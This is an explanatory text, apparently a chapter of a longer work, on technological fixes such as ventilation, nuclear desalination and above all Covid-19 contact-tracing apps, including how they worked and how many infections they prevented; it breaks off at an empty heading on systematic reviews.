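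The law also affects how soon cars get a newer technology, equipment that prevents a drunk person from driving. Lerner writes in *Drunken Driving Is a Persistent Problem but There May Be a Technological Solution* that drunk driving still causes more than 11,000 preventable deaths a year, after four decades of asking people not to do it. Congress wanted the equipment in new American cars from 2026, but first required NHTSA to examine the available technologies and choose the most effective.

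Sætra and Selinger (2024), in *Technological Remedies for Social Problems*, define a techno-fix as a remedy that makes only minimal use of political power or economic incentives to change an individual's behaviour, and that leaves social norms alone. An air-bag law can meet this definition even though the state imposes it, because it puts pressure on a few manufacturers and leaves drivers' habits as they were. A seat-belt law cannot meet it, because it requires drivers to change their habits. Passive protection such as air bags can also be easier to introduce, because a regulator has to supervise a handful of companies instead of every driver.

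Ventilation does for airborne infection something like what air bags do for crashes. An infected person breathes out particles that build up in a closed room, and fresh or filtered air dilutes them. In a well-mixed room, doubling the flow of clean air halves the concentration once it has settled. A standard model, the Wells–Riley equation, turns the dose that a person inhales into a chance of infection:

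chance of infection = 1 − e^(−dose).

If the dose is 0.5, the chance of infection is 39%. Doubling the clean air halves the dose and reduces the chance to 22%, and doubling it again reduces it to 12%. Each doubling requires adding twice as much air as the previous one and prevents fewer infections. Ventilation also protects people less when they talk face to face, because they inhale each other's breath before the room air dilutes it.

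The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2021 that Covid-19 cases were 39% less frequent in elementary schools in Georgia that had improved their ventilation than in those that had not. Many of the schools had improved it by opening windows or doors or using fans, which still requires staff to act. In Italy's Marche region, Giorgio Buonanno and colleagues reported in 2022 that students' risk of infection was at least 74% lower in classrooms with mechanical ventilation than in those that relied on windows.

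Neither study was a randomised trial, and schools that invest in ventilation may be more careful in other ways, so these figures may overstate the equipment's effect. Only 316 of the more than 10,000 Italian classrooms had mechanical ventilation. But the effect is in the direction that physics predicts.

Ventilation requires almost no effort from the people in the room, but owners, caretakers and inspectors have to buy the system, pay for the electricity, replace the filters and check that it is running. In a rented office, the landlord may pay while the tenants' staff benefit, so the landlord has little reason to spend the money unless a building code requires it. A government can put effort into ventilation before an epidemic starts, which it cannot do with distancing.

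### Weinberg's desalination forecast

In 1966 Weinberg made a forecast that is a good test of the three rules. He had "little doubt" that within ten to twenty years huge plants producing both electricity and fresh water would be "springing up on many parched sea coasts of the world". Cities would be able to afford the water at first, and farmers would too once the price eventually fell below ten cents per thousand gallons, though he gave no date for this. People in dry places would then not need to cut their water use.

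By 1986 this had not happened. In 1968, planners abandoned a large nuclear desalting plant off the coast of southern California, one of the regions he had named, as its estimated cost rose. The Soviet Union opened one on the Caspian Sea in 1973, at what is now Aktau in Kazakhstan, and it supplied the city for about 25 years. The few that followed were mostly small.

Desalination spread widely, especially around the Persian Gulf, powered by oil and gas. Many later plants use reverse osmosis, which forces seawater through a membrane and needs much less energy than boiling it. Ten cents in 1966 is worth about a dollar now, and even the cheapest large plants charge around $1.50 per thousand gallons. Weinberg was right that many cities would get drinking water from the sea, but wrong about the reactors and too optimistic about the price.

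Someone applying Sarewitz and Nelson's rules in 1966 would probably have agreed with him, because a desalting plant contains nearly everything needed to turn seawater into fresh water and works in much the same way on any coast. Anyone can also measure its success by how much water it produces and what that water costs.

The difficulty is the standard core. Engineers already knew how to distil seawater and build reactors, but Weinberg was counting on "extremely cheap energy from very large nuclear reactors", and nobody had built a reactor that could supply it. A generous judge might rate the core as medium, which gives a cautious score of 0.74 in Almudi and colleagues' formula, well above the pass mark. A strict judge might rate it as low, which would reduce the cautious score to 0.44. An optimist would approve the project with either rating. In 1966 American electricity companies were ordering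 reactors in large numbers, so a low rating is easier to give with hindsight.

The rules also cover cost only as one of the things people measure afterwards. Nuclear desalination produced drinkable water, but it was useless to farmers because other ways of getting water were cheaper.

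## How were contact-tracing apps meant to work?

Governments hoped that contact-tracing apps would warn people faster than human tracers could. People with Covid-19 often infected others before they felt ill, and human tracers needed days to find the people at risk and ask them to stay at home. An automatic warning might reach those people before they infected anyone else.

In March 2020, Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2020) at Oxford University argued in *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* that a phone app could help to bring R below 1 and so help countries to avoid or leave lockdown. The app would reduce the number of people who had to stay at home, by warning those who had been near an infected person to do so while most others could go out.

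### Why human tracers were too slow

Ferretti and colleagues used the growth of the early epidemic in China to estimate how many people each infected person went on to infect, and by which route.

| Route of infection | People infected per case | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| From someone who does not yet have symptoms | 0.9 | 0.2–1.1 |
| From someone with symptoms | 0.8 | 0.2–1.1 |
| From a contaminated environment | 0.2 | 0.0–1.3 |
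| From someone who never has symptoms | 0.1 | 0.0–1.2 |
| All routes (R) | 2.0 | 1.7–2.5 |

The ranges are wide, and the figure for contaminated environments was mostly an assumption. But the group also examined 40 pairs of patients in which one had almost certainly infected the other, and estimated that 37% of those infections happened before the first patient had symptoms. The model's comparable figure was 55%.

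If everyone with symptoms isolated immediately and infected nobody afterwards, R would fall by only 0.8, to 1.2, and the epidemic would keep growing. People with SARS, the related disease that spread in 2003, infected almost nobody before they had symptoms, so isolating ill people achieved much more.

Controlling Covid-19 meant finding infected people who felt well. Human tracers can do this by interviewing patients and phoning the contacts they name, but patients forget some contacts and cannot name strangers on a train. The work also takes a lot of staff. *Modeling the effect of exposure notification and non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission* (Abueg, Hinch and colleagues, 2021) reports that 22 tracers in King County, Washington, completed 336 first interviews and 941 calls to contacts in two weeks. That is about one interview and three calls per tracer per day, so a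 county with 500 new cases a day would need about 500 tracers. In England, tracers typically reached less than half of the close contacts of people who had tested positive, according to a study cited in *Covid-19 and tracing methodologies* (Scantamburlo, Cortés and colleagues, 2021).

### Isolating cases and quarantining contacts

Ferretti and colleagues modelled different success rates for isolating people with symptoms and for tracing and quarantining their contacts. A 50% success rate for isolation can mean that half of the people with symptoms isolate perfectly, or that all of them isolate but remain half as infectious. For each pair of success rates, the model showed whether the epidemic would grow or shrink.

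Better tracing can make up for some failure to isolate cases. In a simplified calculation, R is 1.2 with perfect isolation, so tracing has to prevent a sixth of the remaining infections to bring R down to 1. If isolation is only half successful, R is 1.6 and tracing has to prevent three-eighths of them.

Delay reduces both success rates because people infect others while they wait. The Oxford group concluded that manual tracing was too slow for this virus and that an app could warn contacts as soon as a case was confirmed.

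They added a caveat that later got much less attention. Their R of 2 came from China, and the epidemic seemed to be growing faster in western Europe. If a higher R was the reason, they wrote, isolation and tracing alone would need "near-universal app usage and near-perfect compliance". The simplified calculation is consistent with this. If R is 3 and the routes keep the same proportions, perfect isolation leaves it at about 1.8, and tracing has to prevent about 44% of the remaining transmission. The group wanted the app to be used alongside other tools, including distancing and hygiene.

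Two weeks later the same group published a more detailed simulation for NHSX, the technology unit of Britain's health service. *Effective Configurations of a Digital Contact Tracing App* (Hinch, Probert and colleagues, 2020) modelled a city of a million people and recommended warning contacts as soon as a user reported symptoms. Waiting for a positive test led to more cases and deaths in the simulation, even if the result came back within 24 hours.

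Acting on symptoms meant many false alarms. The group assumed that between 0.05% and 0.5% of users a day would report symptoms for reasons other than Covid-19, such as flu or mischief. With ten million users, the middle assumption of 0.2% means 20,000 false reports a day, each sending several healthy people home. The version that controlled even the fastest epidemic still quarantined half as many people as lockdown, though prompt testing could release many of them early.

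### One encounter, step by step

Suppose Anna and Ben, who are strangers, sit at neighbouring tables in a café. Both have an app built on the system that Apple and Google released in May 2020. Leith and Farrell (2020), in *Measurement-based evaluation of Google/Apple Exposure Notification API for proximity detection*, describe how it works:

1. Anna's phone generates a random key each day and uses it to produce a new identifier about every ten minutes, or roughly 144 a day. It broadcasts the current identifier about four times a second over Bluetooth, the short-range radio that connects phones to headphones. Because the identifier keeps changing, a stranger cannot easily use it to follow her.
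2. Ben's phone listens for identifiers about every four minutes. It stores Anna's, together with the strength of the signal.
3. A few days later Anna tests positive. If she agrees, her app uploads her recent daily keys to a server.
4. Ben's phone downloads the keys of everyone who has reported a positive test, uses them to recreate the identifiers, and finds that some match the ones it has stored.
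5. The app estimates how close Ben was to Anna and for how long. If the result passes a threshold, it warns him that he has been near an infected person, without naming her.

To estimate distance, the apps use attenuation, the amount by which a signal weakens between two phones. Engineers measure it in decibels (dB), and each extra 10 dB means the signal arrives ten times weaker. Signals generally weaken with distance, so low attenuation suggests that the phones are close together.

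Each country chose its own threshold. In June 2020 the Swiss app counted each minute with attenuation below 50 dB in full and each minute between 50 and 55 dB as half a minute, and warned the user if the total exceeded 15. If Ben's phone recorded 12 minutes below 50 dB and eight minutes between 50 and 55 dB, his total would be 12 + 4 = 16 and he would get a warning. With only five minutes between 50 and 55 dB, his total would be 14.5 and he would get no warning.

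The NHS app for England and Wales also considered how close the meeting was to the start of the infected person's symptoms. According to slides from the Institute for Disease Modeling (2023), it scored contact in separate 30-minute windows and multiplied the score by 2.5 if the meeting fell between two days before symptoms began and three days after. The multiplier was 1 from the fourth day to the ninth, and zero at any other time.

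### Central and decentralised storage

Engineers disagreed about where the matching should happen. In a centralised design, Anna's phone uploads the identifiers it has *received*, and a server run by the health authority works out whose they are and sends the warnings. In a decentralised design, her phone uploads the keys behind the identifiers it has *sent*, and other people's phones do the matching. Scantamburlo and colleagues cite the ROBERT protocol as an example of central storage.

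Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, from a group of mostly European universities, developed the best-known decentralised protocol, DP-3T, and described it in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (2020). Switzerland's app used it. *A Survey of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (2020) explains that health officials determine when a patient became contagious, and the patient's phone uploads only the keys from that date onwards. The phone then switches to a new key so that nobody can track the patient afterwards.

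A central server gives the authority a partial record of who met whom, which a government could misuse. Decentralised storage also carries a privacy risk, because it publishes information about infected people. A shopkeeper could record the identifiers that reach a phone on the counter, note who was in the shop, and later find out which customer had tested positive. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) concludes that DP-3T protects contacts better than infected people, about whom it reveals too much unless designers add further safeguards.

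Central storage also had practical advantages. AlgorithmWatch's *Digital contact tracing apps*, a review of the early evidence, describes an argument by Lucie White and Philippe van Basshuysen that centralised apps could have acted on reports of infection before a test confirmed them. If the person who made the report then tests negative, a server with a record of the people it warned can notify them to stop isolating, which is how Hinch and colleagues proposed to limit the harm from false alarms.

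The server could also extend a warning beyond an infected person's direct contacts. In the Oxford simulation, controlling the fastest-growing epidemics required quarantining contacts' households as well. But using models based on data from real encounters, *Effect of manual and digital contact tracing on COVID-19 outbreaks* found that tracing contacts of contacts added little benefit except at very high adoption, and *Digital proximity tracing on empirical contact networks for pandemic control* found it ineffective. Governments therefore probably gave up little infection control by choosing a design that could not trace beyond direct contacts.

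Apple and Google settled much of the dispute with a joint system. They announced it on 10 April 2020 and later built it into their phone operating systems, as *Contact Tracing Apps* recounts. The system let different makes of phone exchange identifiers if their users opted in. The Markup (2020) reported that it did not collect location data or let apps store its data on central servers. Google allowed only health authorities' apps to use it, except for approved testing.

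A government could still build a centralised app without Apple and Google's system, but iPhones limited an ordinary app's use of Bluetooth while the screen was off. Britain tried this and gave up in June 2020, so the two companies had in effect decided a question of public health policy. They also banned apps that used their system from collecting location data, so an app could alert users that they had been exposed but could not show officials that several infected people had visited the same café.

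### How well Bluetooth measured distance

Public transport was an obvious use for the apps, since passengers rarely know each other's names. It was also a hard test for Bluetooth, because metal reflects radio waves. Leith and Farrell gave phones to seven volunteers on a Dublin tram, seated them at various distances for 15 minutes at a time, and took measurements for 108 pairs of phone positions. They then applied the rules that three national apps used in June 2020.

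The Swiss rule would have produced no warnings, although about half of the pairs were within two metres of each other. The paper's summary gives the same result for the German rule, but its detailed results show that the rule detected 9% of the close pairs and wrongly flagged 9% of the distant ones. The Italian rule counted almost any signal a phone could pick up. It detected about half of the close pairs and wrongly flagged about half of the distant ones, so it did no better than random guessing.

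How people held their phones was part of the problem. When volunteers changed seats, the attenuation between the same two seats often rose or fell by 10 dB. The two Swiss thresholds were only 5 dB apart, so a different grip could change a minute from counting in full to not counting at all.

In a companion paper, Leith and Farrell (2021) repeated the test on a parked double-decker bus. They took measurements for 60 pairs of positions, with each pair within two metres of each other for at least 15 minutes. The Swiss rule again produced no warnings. A looser rule detected 5% of the pairs, or 8% when the required time fell to ten minutes.

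These were small experiments with Android phones in metal vehicles, and the rules were early ones that countries could adjust. The NHS app did better in tests. *A methodology for evaluating digital contact tracing apps* reports that it flagged 69% of the contacts it should have (the true positive rate) and 45% of those it should not have (the false positive rate). Suppose Anna spends time near 100 users who meet the definition of a close contact and 300 who don't. The app would flag 69 of the first group and 135 of the second, so only about a third of the warnings would go to close contacts.

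Evidence from infections is more encouraging. Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2023), in *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts*, compared the NHS app's measurements with whether the people it warned later reported a positive test. People with higher risk scores were more likely to report an infection, and the chance of a reported infection initially rose by about 1.1 percentage points per hour of exposure. Exposures that led to infection typically lasted about six hours.

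The length of contact helps to reconcile these findings with the tram test. A phone that scans every four minutes takes only three or four readings in a quarter of an hour, and the way someone holds it can distort them all. Over six hours it takes about 90, and many of the errors average out. Bluetooth was therefore unreliable for brief encounters between strangers, which human tracers were also likely to miss, but more reliable for the long encounters that caused most infections. However, the large study covered only people whom the app had warned, so it provides little evidence of how many infections the app missed.

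### The adoption-squared rule

An app can record a meeting only if both people are using it. Suppose a share p of the population uses the app, and users are no more likely to meet one another than to meet anyone else. The infected person is a user with probability p, and so is the contact. The chance that both are users is

p × p = p².

A contact-tracing app can detect a contact only if both people use it, so if 60% of people use the app, it can detect at most 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of contacts. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app*, by Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, reports that 28% of the population of England and Wales regularly used the app in late 2020. At that level of use, the maximum is about 8%.

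The app can detect a contact only if both people use it, so each user makes it more useful to the others. Raising adoption from 28% to 29% adds about 0.6 percentage points to the share of contacts the app can detect, while raising it from 60% to 61% adds 1.2. The first person to install the app gets no benefit from it, whereas a seat belt protects its wearer even if nobody else has one.

Detecting a contact prevents infections only if the contact responds. Ferretti and colleagues accordingly calculated the success of tracing as

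p² × chance of detecting an infectious contact × reduction in that contact's infectiousness.

With 60% adoption, an 80% chance of detection, and contacts who become 75% less infectious because of the warning, the result is 0.6² × 0.8 × 0.75, or about 22%. In the simplified calculation with an R of 2, that is enough to stop the epidemic if about nine in ten people with symptoms isolate perfectly, but far from enough if half do. With 28% adoption, the same calculation gives less than 5%.

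Detecting even a small share of contacts can noticeably reduce infections over time. If an app lowers R by 2%, from 1.10 to 1.078, then after ten rounds of infection 100 cases would grow to about 212 a round instead of 259, or 18% fewer. Hinch and colleagues found that deaths fell roughly linearly as adoption rose, because the effect of R on the size of the epidemic offset the effect of squaring adoption. The adoption-squared rule therefore describes how many contacts an app can detect, but is a poor guide to the share of infections it prevents.

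### What happens when users cluster

People who use an app tend to know others who use it. According to *The impact of homophily on digital proximity tracing* (2021), adoption varies with age, income and nationality, and people mix mostly with others like themselves, a tendency called homophily.

An app can detect a contact only if both people use it, so the share of all contacts it can detect is the adoption rate multiplied by the chance that a user's contact is also a user. With 28% adoption and random mixing, that chance is also 28%, and the app can detect about 8% of contacts. If half of users' contacts are users, it can detect 14%. Knowledge at Wharton argued on similar grounds that the apps would work only in fairly tight communities with high adoption, such as universities.

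But clustering means that non-users spend more of their time with one another, and the app does nothing to prevent infections between them. Suppose R is 1.5 and the app prevents every infection between two users. With 28% adoption, R falls to about 1.40 if people mix randomly, about 1.37 if half of users' contacts are users, and about 1.41 if four-fifths are. If users and non-users never meet, the app has no effect on the epidemic among non-users, where R remains 1.5.

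Clustering of app users therefore helps only in moderation, and can do harm beyond that. *Epidemic Spreading and Digital Contact Tracing* (2021) reached a similar conclusion with a network model, in which each level of adoption had an amount of clustering that made it hardest for an epidemic to start. In practice, the people without the app may be those who most need protection. AlgorithmWatch cites a French survey in which the poorest people, who were at greater risk from the virus, were also the most reluctant to use an app.

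### Did the apps need 60% adoption?

In the simulation by Hinch and colleagues, the epidemic stopped if 80% of smartphone owners used a contact-tracing app. About 70% of people in Britain had a smartphone, so this meant 56% of the population. The result led many people to believe that an app was useless unless 60% of the population installed it.

The result depended on a good deal of behaviour besides installing an app. The model assumed that:

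- people over 70 stayed shielded after lockdown;
- 80% of people with symptoms isolated, along with their households, whether or not they had the app;
- everyone who received a warning began to isolate, and only 2% a day gave up;
- the app registered 80% of the contacts between its users;
- warnings went out when users reported symptoms.

Most European apps alerted contacts only after a positive test, unlike the app behind the 56% figure. The Oxford group had said that this delay would lead to more deaths. However, the model used one pessimistic assumption, that everyone under 70 would mix as freely as before the pandemic. The group noted that some distancing would probably continue.

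The University of Oxford's *Digital contact tracing can slow or even stop coronavirus transmission* (2020) announced the result on 16 April, rounding it to "around half" in one place and "approximately 60%" in another. Christophe Fraser, the senior author, said in the same sentence as the 60% figure that the group expected the app to reduce cases and deaths even with fewer users. The announcement also estimated that the app would avert one infection for every one or two users.

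News reports often left out the second half of Fraser's sentence. BBC Science Focus' *Coronavirus* reported that an app could stop the pandemic "only if 80 per cent of smartphone users download it", which is close to the model's result for *stopping* the epidemic. By the autumn, PoliticsHome's *The NHS Covid-19 App Has Only Had Half The Downloads* said an app needed 56% of the population "to be effective in helping stop the coronavirus", which makes any lower figure look like failure.

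Fraser gave a figure of roughly 60% for stopping the epidemic, but not as the minimum for an app to do any good. AlgorithmWatch therefore goes slightly too far in saying that the Oxford study never claimed a 60% threshold.

Abueg and colleagues, a team from Google and Oxford that included some of the same researchers, later modelled lower adoption in three counties in Washington state. They estimated that 15% adoption would reduce infections by about 8% and deaths by about 6%. With 75% adoption, simulated infections fell by 56% to 81%, depending on the county and the run. Google had helped to build the system, so it had an interest in a favourable answer. The team described its results as an exploration of possible outcomes, not a prediction.

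The paper also estimated how much additional social contact an app could offset. With fully staffed manual tracing in place, adoption by 22–37% of the population offset the extra infections from moving 10–20% of the way back to normal levels of contact. An app could therefore replace only some distancing, and even a modest reopening would require a large share of the population to use it. The paper concluded that continued distancing was essential.

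Other modellers arrived at very different adoption thresholds. *Quality and Adoption of COVID-19 Tracing Apps and Recommendations for Development* lists estimates ranging from 30%, if the virus is spreading only moderately, to 90–95%, if people stop distancing altogether. The low and high estimates assume different conditions, and masks and distancing lower R, which reduces how much transmission the app has to prevent. *Effectiveness modelling of digital contact-tracing solutions for tackling the COVID-19 pandemic* concludes that nobody can give a single minimum figure.

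In a survey for the Oxford team before the launch, 73.6% of British respondents said they would be likely to install an app. In practice, 28% regularly used the NHS app, half of the 56% in the simulation. The Oxford group estimated that an app with that many users could slow the epidemic but had little chance of stopping it without other measures.

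## How many infections did contact-tracing apps prevent?

The NHS app for England and Wales probably prevented several hundred thousand recorded cases of Covid-19 in its first year, and may have prevented more than a million. Nobody ran a randomised trial of the app, so these figures depend on models and comparisons between places. The available estimates for other countries are much smaller, and several evaluations measured only how many contacts an app found. Prevented infections cannot be counted directly, so every estimate compares what happened with what researchers think would have happened without the app.

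### The NHS app's first three months

Wymant and colleagues estimated in two ways how many cases the app averted between its launch on 24 September 2020 and the end of that year. *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app* (Kendall, 2021), a co-author's summary, gives both results. Modelling based on the number of warnings suggested 284,000 cases (range 108,000 to 450,000), while a comparison of areas with more and fewer users suggested 594,000 (range 317,000 to 914,000). There were 1.9 million recorded cases in the same period, so the wave might have been 5% to 48% larger without the app.

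The modelling estimate is the product of five quantities. We can roughly reproduce it using the number of warnings that Sun, Shaw and colleagues (2022) give in *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app*:

1. The app sent about 1.7 million warnings.
2. About 6% of the people who received one later tested positive, which makes 102,000 infected people.
3. Suppose that half of the infections each of them would cause still lay ahead when the warning arrived, and that they had no other reason yet to think they were infected.
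4. Wymant and colleagues assumed that a warning led people to cut their risky contacts by 60%. Half of 60% is 30%, so the warnings did as much good as stopping 30,600 infected people from infecting anybody.
5. Each of those 30,600 people would have started a chain of further cases. To reach 284,000, the average chain must contain about nine.

A chain of nine is plausible. When R is close to 1, each case leads to about one more, five or six days later, so a chain that begins halfway through a 14-week period has about nine cases by the end. But with chains that long, the warned users would have directly caused only about 30,000 of the averted cases. The rest come from later in the chains, which nobody could observe.

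The area comparison doesn't require any assumption about what people did after a warning. Wymant and colleagues matched neighbouring local authorities and checked whether those with more app users had fewer cases. Kendall writes that places with more users certainly had fewer cases, but it was hard to tell how much of the difference was due to the app. People who install a contact-tracing app may also be more careful in other ways, or find it easier to work from home. Matching neighbouring areas removes some of these differences, but probably not all.

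*Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) gives two likely reasons why the area comparison produced about twice as many averted cases as the modelling. First, the app helped in ways that the modelling leaves out. Some users may have met fewer people to avoid getting a warning, and the app also made it easier to book a test. Second, some of the difference between areas had nothing to do with the app, in which case 594,000 is too high. The data cannot show how much each reason contributed. The two ranges overlap between 317,000 and 450,000, so the methods do not contradict each other.

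A change to the app's settings provides better evidence that it worked. On 29 October 2020, a new version lowered the threshold for a warning, and each case then led to about 2.9 times as many warnings as before. The app's estimated effect on cases grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. If areas with more users had fewer cases only because their residents were more careful, a software update should not have increased the difference.

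The modelling estimate is less useful as a test here, because more warnings automatically produce a larger estimate. The four-week lockdown that England began on 5 November also makes the app's effect harder to isolate, because areas with many app users may have followed the lockdown rules more closely.

### The estimate for the first year

Kendall and colleagues extended the modelling to September 2021. They estimated that in its first year the app's warnings averted about 1 million cases (range 450,000 to 1.4 million), 44,000 hospital cases (20,000 to 60,000) and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000). The app sent about 7 million warnings in that time, or seven for every case averted. The team had a stake in the result, as it included the UK Health Security Agency, which was responsible for the app, and Oxford researchers who had proposed such an app in 2020.

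The researchers could not repeat the area comparison for the whole year, so the first-year figure comes from the modelling alone. People travelled more once restrictions eased in the spring, so an infection that the app prevented in one area might otherwise have led to cases in another. Immunity from vaccines and earlier infections also differed between areas.

The number of warnings comes from app data and is fairly reliable, but the share of warned people who were infected is much less certain. The team estimated that share from the people who reported a positive test soon after a warning. The estimate is probably too low, because some infected people never took a test or never entered the result. Until the spring of 2021, people without symptoms could not get a free laboratory test even after a warning.

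The team knew much less about how soon people would otherwise have discovered that they were infected. A warning achieves little if it arrives on the day symptoms start, or after a friend has already phoned to warn the person. Kendall and colleagues chose plausible values for this timing and did not attribute to the app anything a person did after learning of the risk in another way.

They had equally little data on what people did after a warning. The central estimate assumes that users cut their risky contacts by 60% until 17 May 2021, and by 40% after that, when public attitudes and official advice had changed. The team also tried values from 38% to 82% for the earlier period and from 20% to 60% for the later one. The estimated number of cases averted is proportional to this reduction, so if people cut their contacts by only half as much, the app averted half as many cases, and if nobody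 changed their behaviour after a warning, it averted none.

The estimate also assumes that nothing else would have been different without the app. But if cases had risen faster, ministers might have imposed restrictions sooner, and frightened people might have stayed at home without being told to. Some of the million extra cases would then not have happened, making the estimate too high. The missing tests and the app's indirect benefits would make it too low, and nobody knows which error is larger.

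The team estimated the deaths averted by multiplying the number of averted cases by the share of cases that ended in death. This share was 1.9% in the wave caused by the Alpha variant and 0.2% in the Delta wave, when most vulnerable people had been vaccinated. Each case averted in the Alpha wave therefore adds more than nine times as many averted deaths to the estimate as one averted in the Delta wave.

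Applying these rates assumes that app users, and everyone they might have infected, are typical of the population of England. Kendall and colleagues accept that this is unlikely for short chains of transmission, since people tend to infect others like themselves. The assumption is more reasonable for long chains, which have time to spread from a young app user to an elderly person. If users were healthier than average, the estimate of 9,600 deaths prevented is probably somewhat too high.

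All these figures refer to recorded cases. The Office for National Statistics estimated that the number of people infected was 1.5 to 3 times the official case count, so the app probably prevented more infections than recorded cases.

The app's own data show more directly that it tended to warn the right people. Users who had recently received a warning usually had more than three times the odds of reporting a positive test that other users did. The ratio never fell below 2.4, and it reached 77 in May 2021, mainly because few people in the country were infected then. On 27 April, the app had also begun to recommend a test to users it warned, so more of those who were infected may have found out. These figures do not show whether people stayed at home after a warning.

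### The Isle of Wight

The government tried its first app on the Isle of Wight in May 2020, and R on the island fell from 1.3 to 0.5. That drop is much larger than any effect claimed for the later national app, and too large for the app to have caused alone.

A fall from 1.3 to 0.5 means about 62% fewer infections. By the adoption-squared rule, an app could do this only if at least 78% of islanders used it (0.78 × 0.78 is about 0.61). It would also have had to detect every contact, and everyone it warned would have had to isolate perfectly and at once. No voluntary app came close to meeting these conditions.

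The app was one part of the new Test and Trace programme, which also gave islanders tests and human contact tracers. Kendall and colleagues say they had no data to separate the app's effect from the rest. The country was still under tight restrictions, and the island had so few cases that a small outbreak starting or ending could change its R considerably. The improvement may well have been real, and the programme as a whole may deserve some credit. But Britain abandoned this centralised app the following month, so even a clear result would have been weak evidence about the version that replaced it.

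### Norway's measurements of contacts

Norway's first app, Smittestopp, stored contacts on a central server, which gave researchers a record of the contacts themselves that the NHS app could not provide. Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues (2021), in *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing*, analysed 18 days of anonymised data from the spring of 2020, before Norway suspended the app. The data covered more than 26 million contacts between about 545,000 phones, which represented 12.5% of the country's adults.

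They compared the two phones' records of each meeting and estimated that the app detected about 80% of close contacts between its users. If an Android phone recorded 100 meetings with iPhones, and the iPhones recorded 53 of the same meetings, then iPhones detected Android phones about 53% of the time. Android phones detected one another 74% of the time, and the other combinations were all close to 54%. The server needed a record from only one of the two phones, so the app missed a meeting only when both phones did. If two iPhones each have a 54% chance of detecting the other, both will miss the meeting 0.46 × 0.46, or 21%, of the time.

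This method assumes that the two phones fail independently, but a body or a metal shelf between them weakens the signal in both directions, so both will often miss the same meeting. Nobody can count the meetings that neither phone recorded, so the true figure may be below 80%. The result also depends on central storage. In a decentralised app, a contact is warned only if their own phone detected the meeting. With these detection rates, that would have happened in about 59% of meetings if half of users had iPhones. Apple and Google's system probably made iPhones better at detecting meetings, but Elmokashfi and colleagues note that nobody had been able to verify this in an app in public use.

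The 80% figure applies only to meetings between two app users. If adults mixed at random, the app would detect just over 1% of all meetings between them at 12.5% adoption, and about 30% at 60% adoption.

The study also estimated that at least 11% of the close contacts the app found were between strangers, whom a human tracer probably could not have identified. The researchers had no list of who knew whom, so they treated pairs who met on at least seven days as acquaintances and trained a program to recognise acquaintances from the pattern of meetings. By the researchers' own definitions, the program classified contacts of 15 minutes or more with 89% accuracy. When it had too little information about a pair, the researchers counted them as acquaintances, so 11% is a cautious figure. Norway was also under restrictions at the time, and people presumably met more strangers once bars and concert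 halls reopened.

Elmokashfi and colleagues had no data on who was infected, so they put their detection rates into the 2020 model by Ferretti and colleagues. With an R of 2.7, 95% of people would have to use the app to stop the epidemic. With an R of 1.5, which other measures might achieve, about 40% would be enough if infected people isolated quickly and effectively. These are forecasts for a much more widely used app, not estimates of how many infections Smittestopp prevented.

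### Canada, Switzerland and Australia

Sun and colleagues adapted Wymant's modelling to COVID Alert, the Canadian app. They estimated that the app prevented between 6,284 and 10,894 infections and between 57 and 101 deaths in six provinces from March to July 2021. The prevented infections equalled 1.6–2.9% of the recorded cases there. Only about 9% of people in those provinces used the app.

The Canadian app collected so little data that the team had to take the most important values from British and American studies. They assumed that 5% or 6% of the people who received a warning were infected, and that quarantine was 45% or 65% effective. The estimates of 6,284 and 10,894 differ only because the first uses the two lower values and the second uses the two higher ones, so the range doesn't account for any other source of error. If Canadians responded to warnings differently from people in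 Britain or Washington state, the true number could easily lie outside it.

The paper's most striking result comes from Newfoundland and Labrador, where about 23% of people used the app. Sun and colleagues estimated that it averted between 172 and 298 cases in a province that recorded only 439, and they took this as a sign of what wide adoption could achieve. But the app sent just 564 warnings. Under the team's own assumptions, those warnings had the same effect as stopping between six and eleven people from infecting anyone. For the estimate to be right, each of those people would have had to start a chain of 27 cases, whereas Ontario's figures imply chains of about seven. The model also does not allow for the response of the provincial authorities, who would surely have acted if an outbreak had grown that much.

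Sun and colleagues also examined official or research data for eight other places with similar apps. They found estimates of averted cases for only three: the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Washington state.

| Place | Period | Cases averted | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales (modelling) | September–December 2020 | 284,000 | 4,100 |
| England and Wales (area comparison) | September–December 2020 | 594,000 | 8,700 |
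| England and Wales (modelling) | September 2020–September 2021 | 1,000,000 | 9,600 |
| Netherlands | October 2020–May 2021 | 45,000 | 271 |
| Washington state | December 2020–April 2021 | 8,500 | 40–115 |
| Canada (six provinces) | March–July 2021 | 6,284–10,894 | 57–101 |

The table is a poor guide to which app worked best. England and Wales have more than three times as many people as the Netherlands and nearly eight times as many as Washington state. The periods also include different waves, and an app can prevent more infections when the virus is spreading widely. Still, adoption probably explains part of the gap, since about a quarter of people in England and Wales used their app, compared with 10–16% in the Netherlands.

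*Automated Exposure Notification for COVID-19* (Samuels, Boskov and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of the SwissCovid app in Zurich. For every 1,000 contacts whom human tracers told to quarantine, about 50 people received the same instruction because of the app, and 17% of those 50, or eight or nine people, tested positive. This is a modest but useful addition to the tracers' work, if they had not already found the same people.

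The Swiss figure of 17% is not comparable with the 6% in England and Wales. The NHS app's warnings did not at first include an instruction to take a test, so there were fewer chances to detect infections among the people who received them.

The most discouraging evaluation comes from Australia, where researchers checked the COVIDSafe app against the records of human tracers in New South Wales from May to November 2020. The app detected only 15% of the close contacts it should have, according to *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness*, which covers digital contact tracing in the Western Pacific. Only 39% of the people it flagged were close contacts. It found 17 close contacts whom the tracers had missed, or 0.07% of all those recorded. If 6% of those 17 were infected, as in England and Wales, the app found about one infected person in six months.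 It also made extra work for the tracers, who had to sort the real contacts from the others.

New South Wales had few cases at the time and enough tracers to follow them up, so there were few contacts left for an app to find. COVIDSafe might have added more in a large epidemic that overwhelmed the tracers, but it would not have been any better at detecting contacts. In addition, 22% of the people who caught the virus used the app, compared with 44% of the general population.

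### What the systematic reviews found

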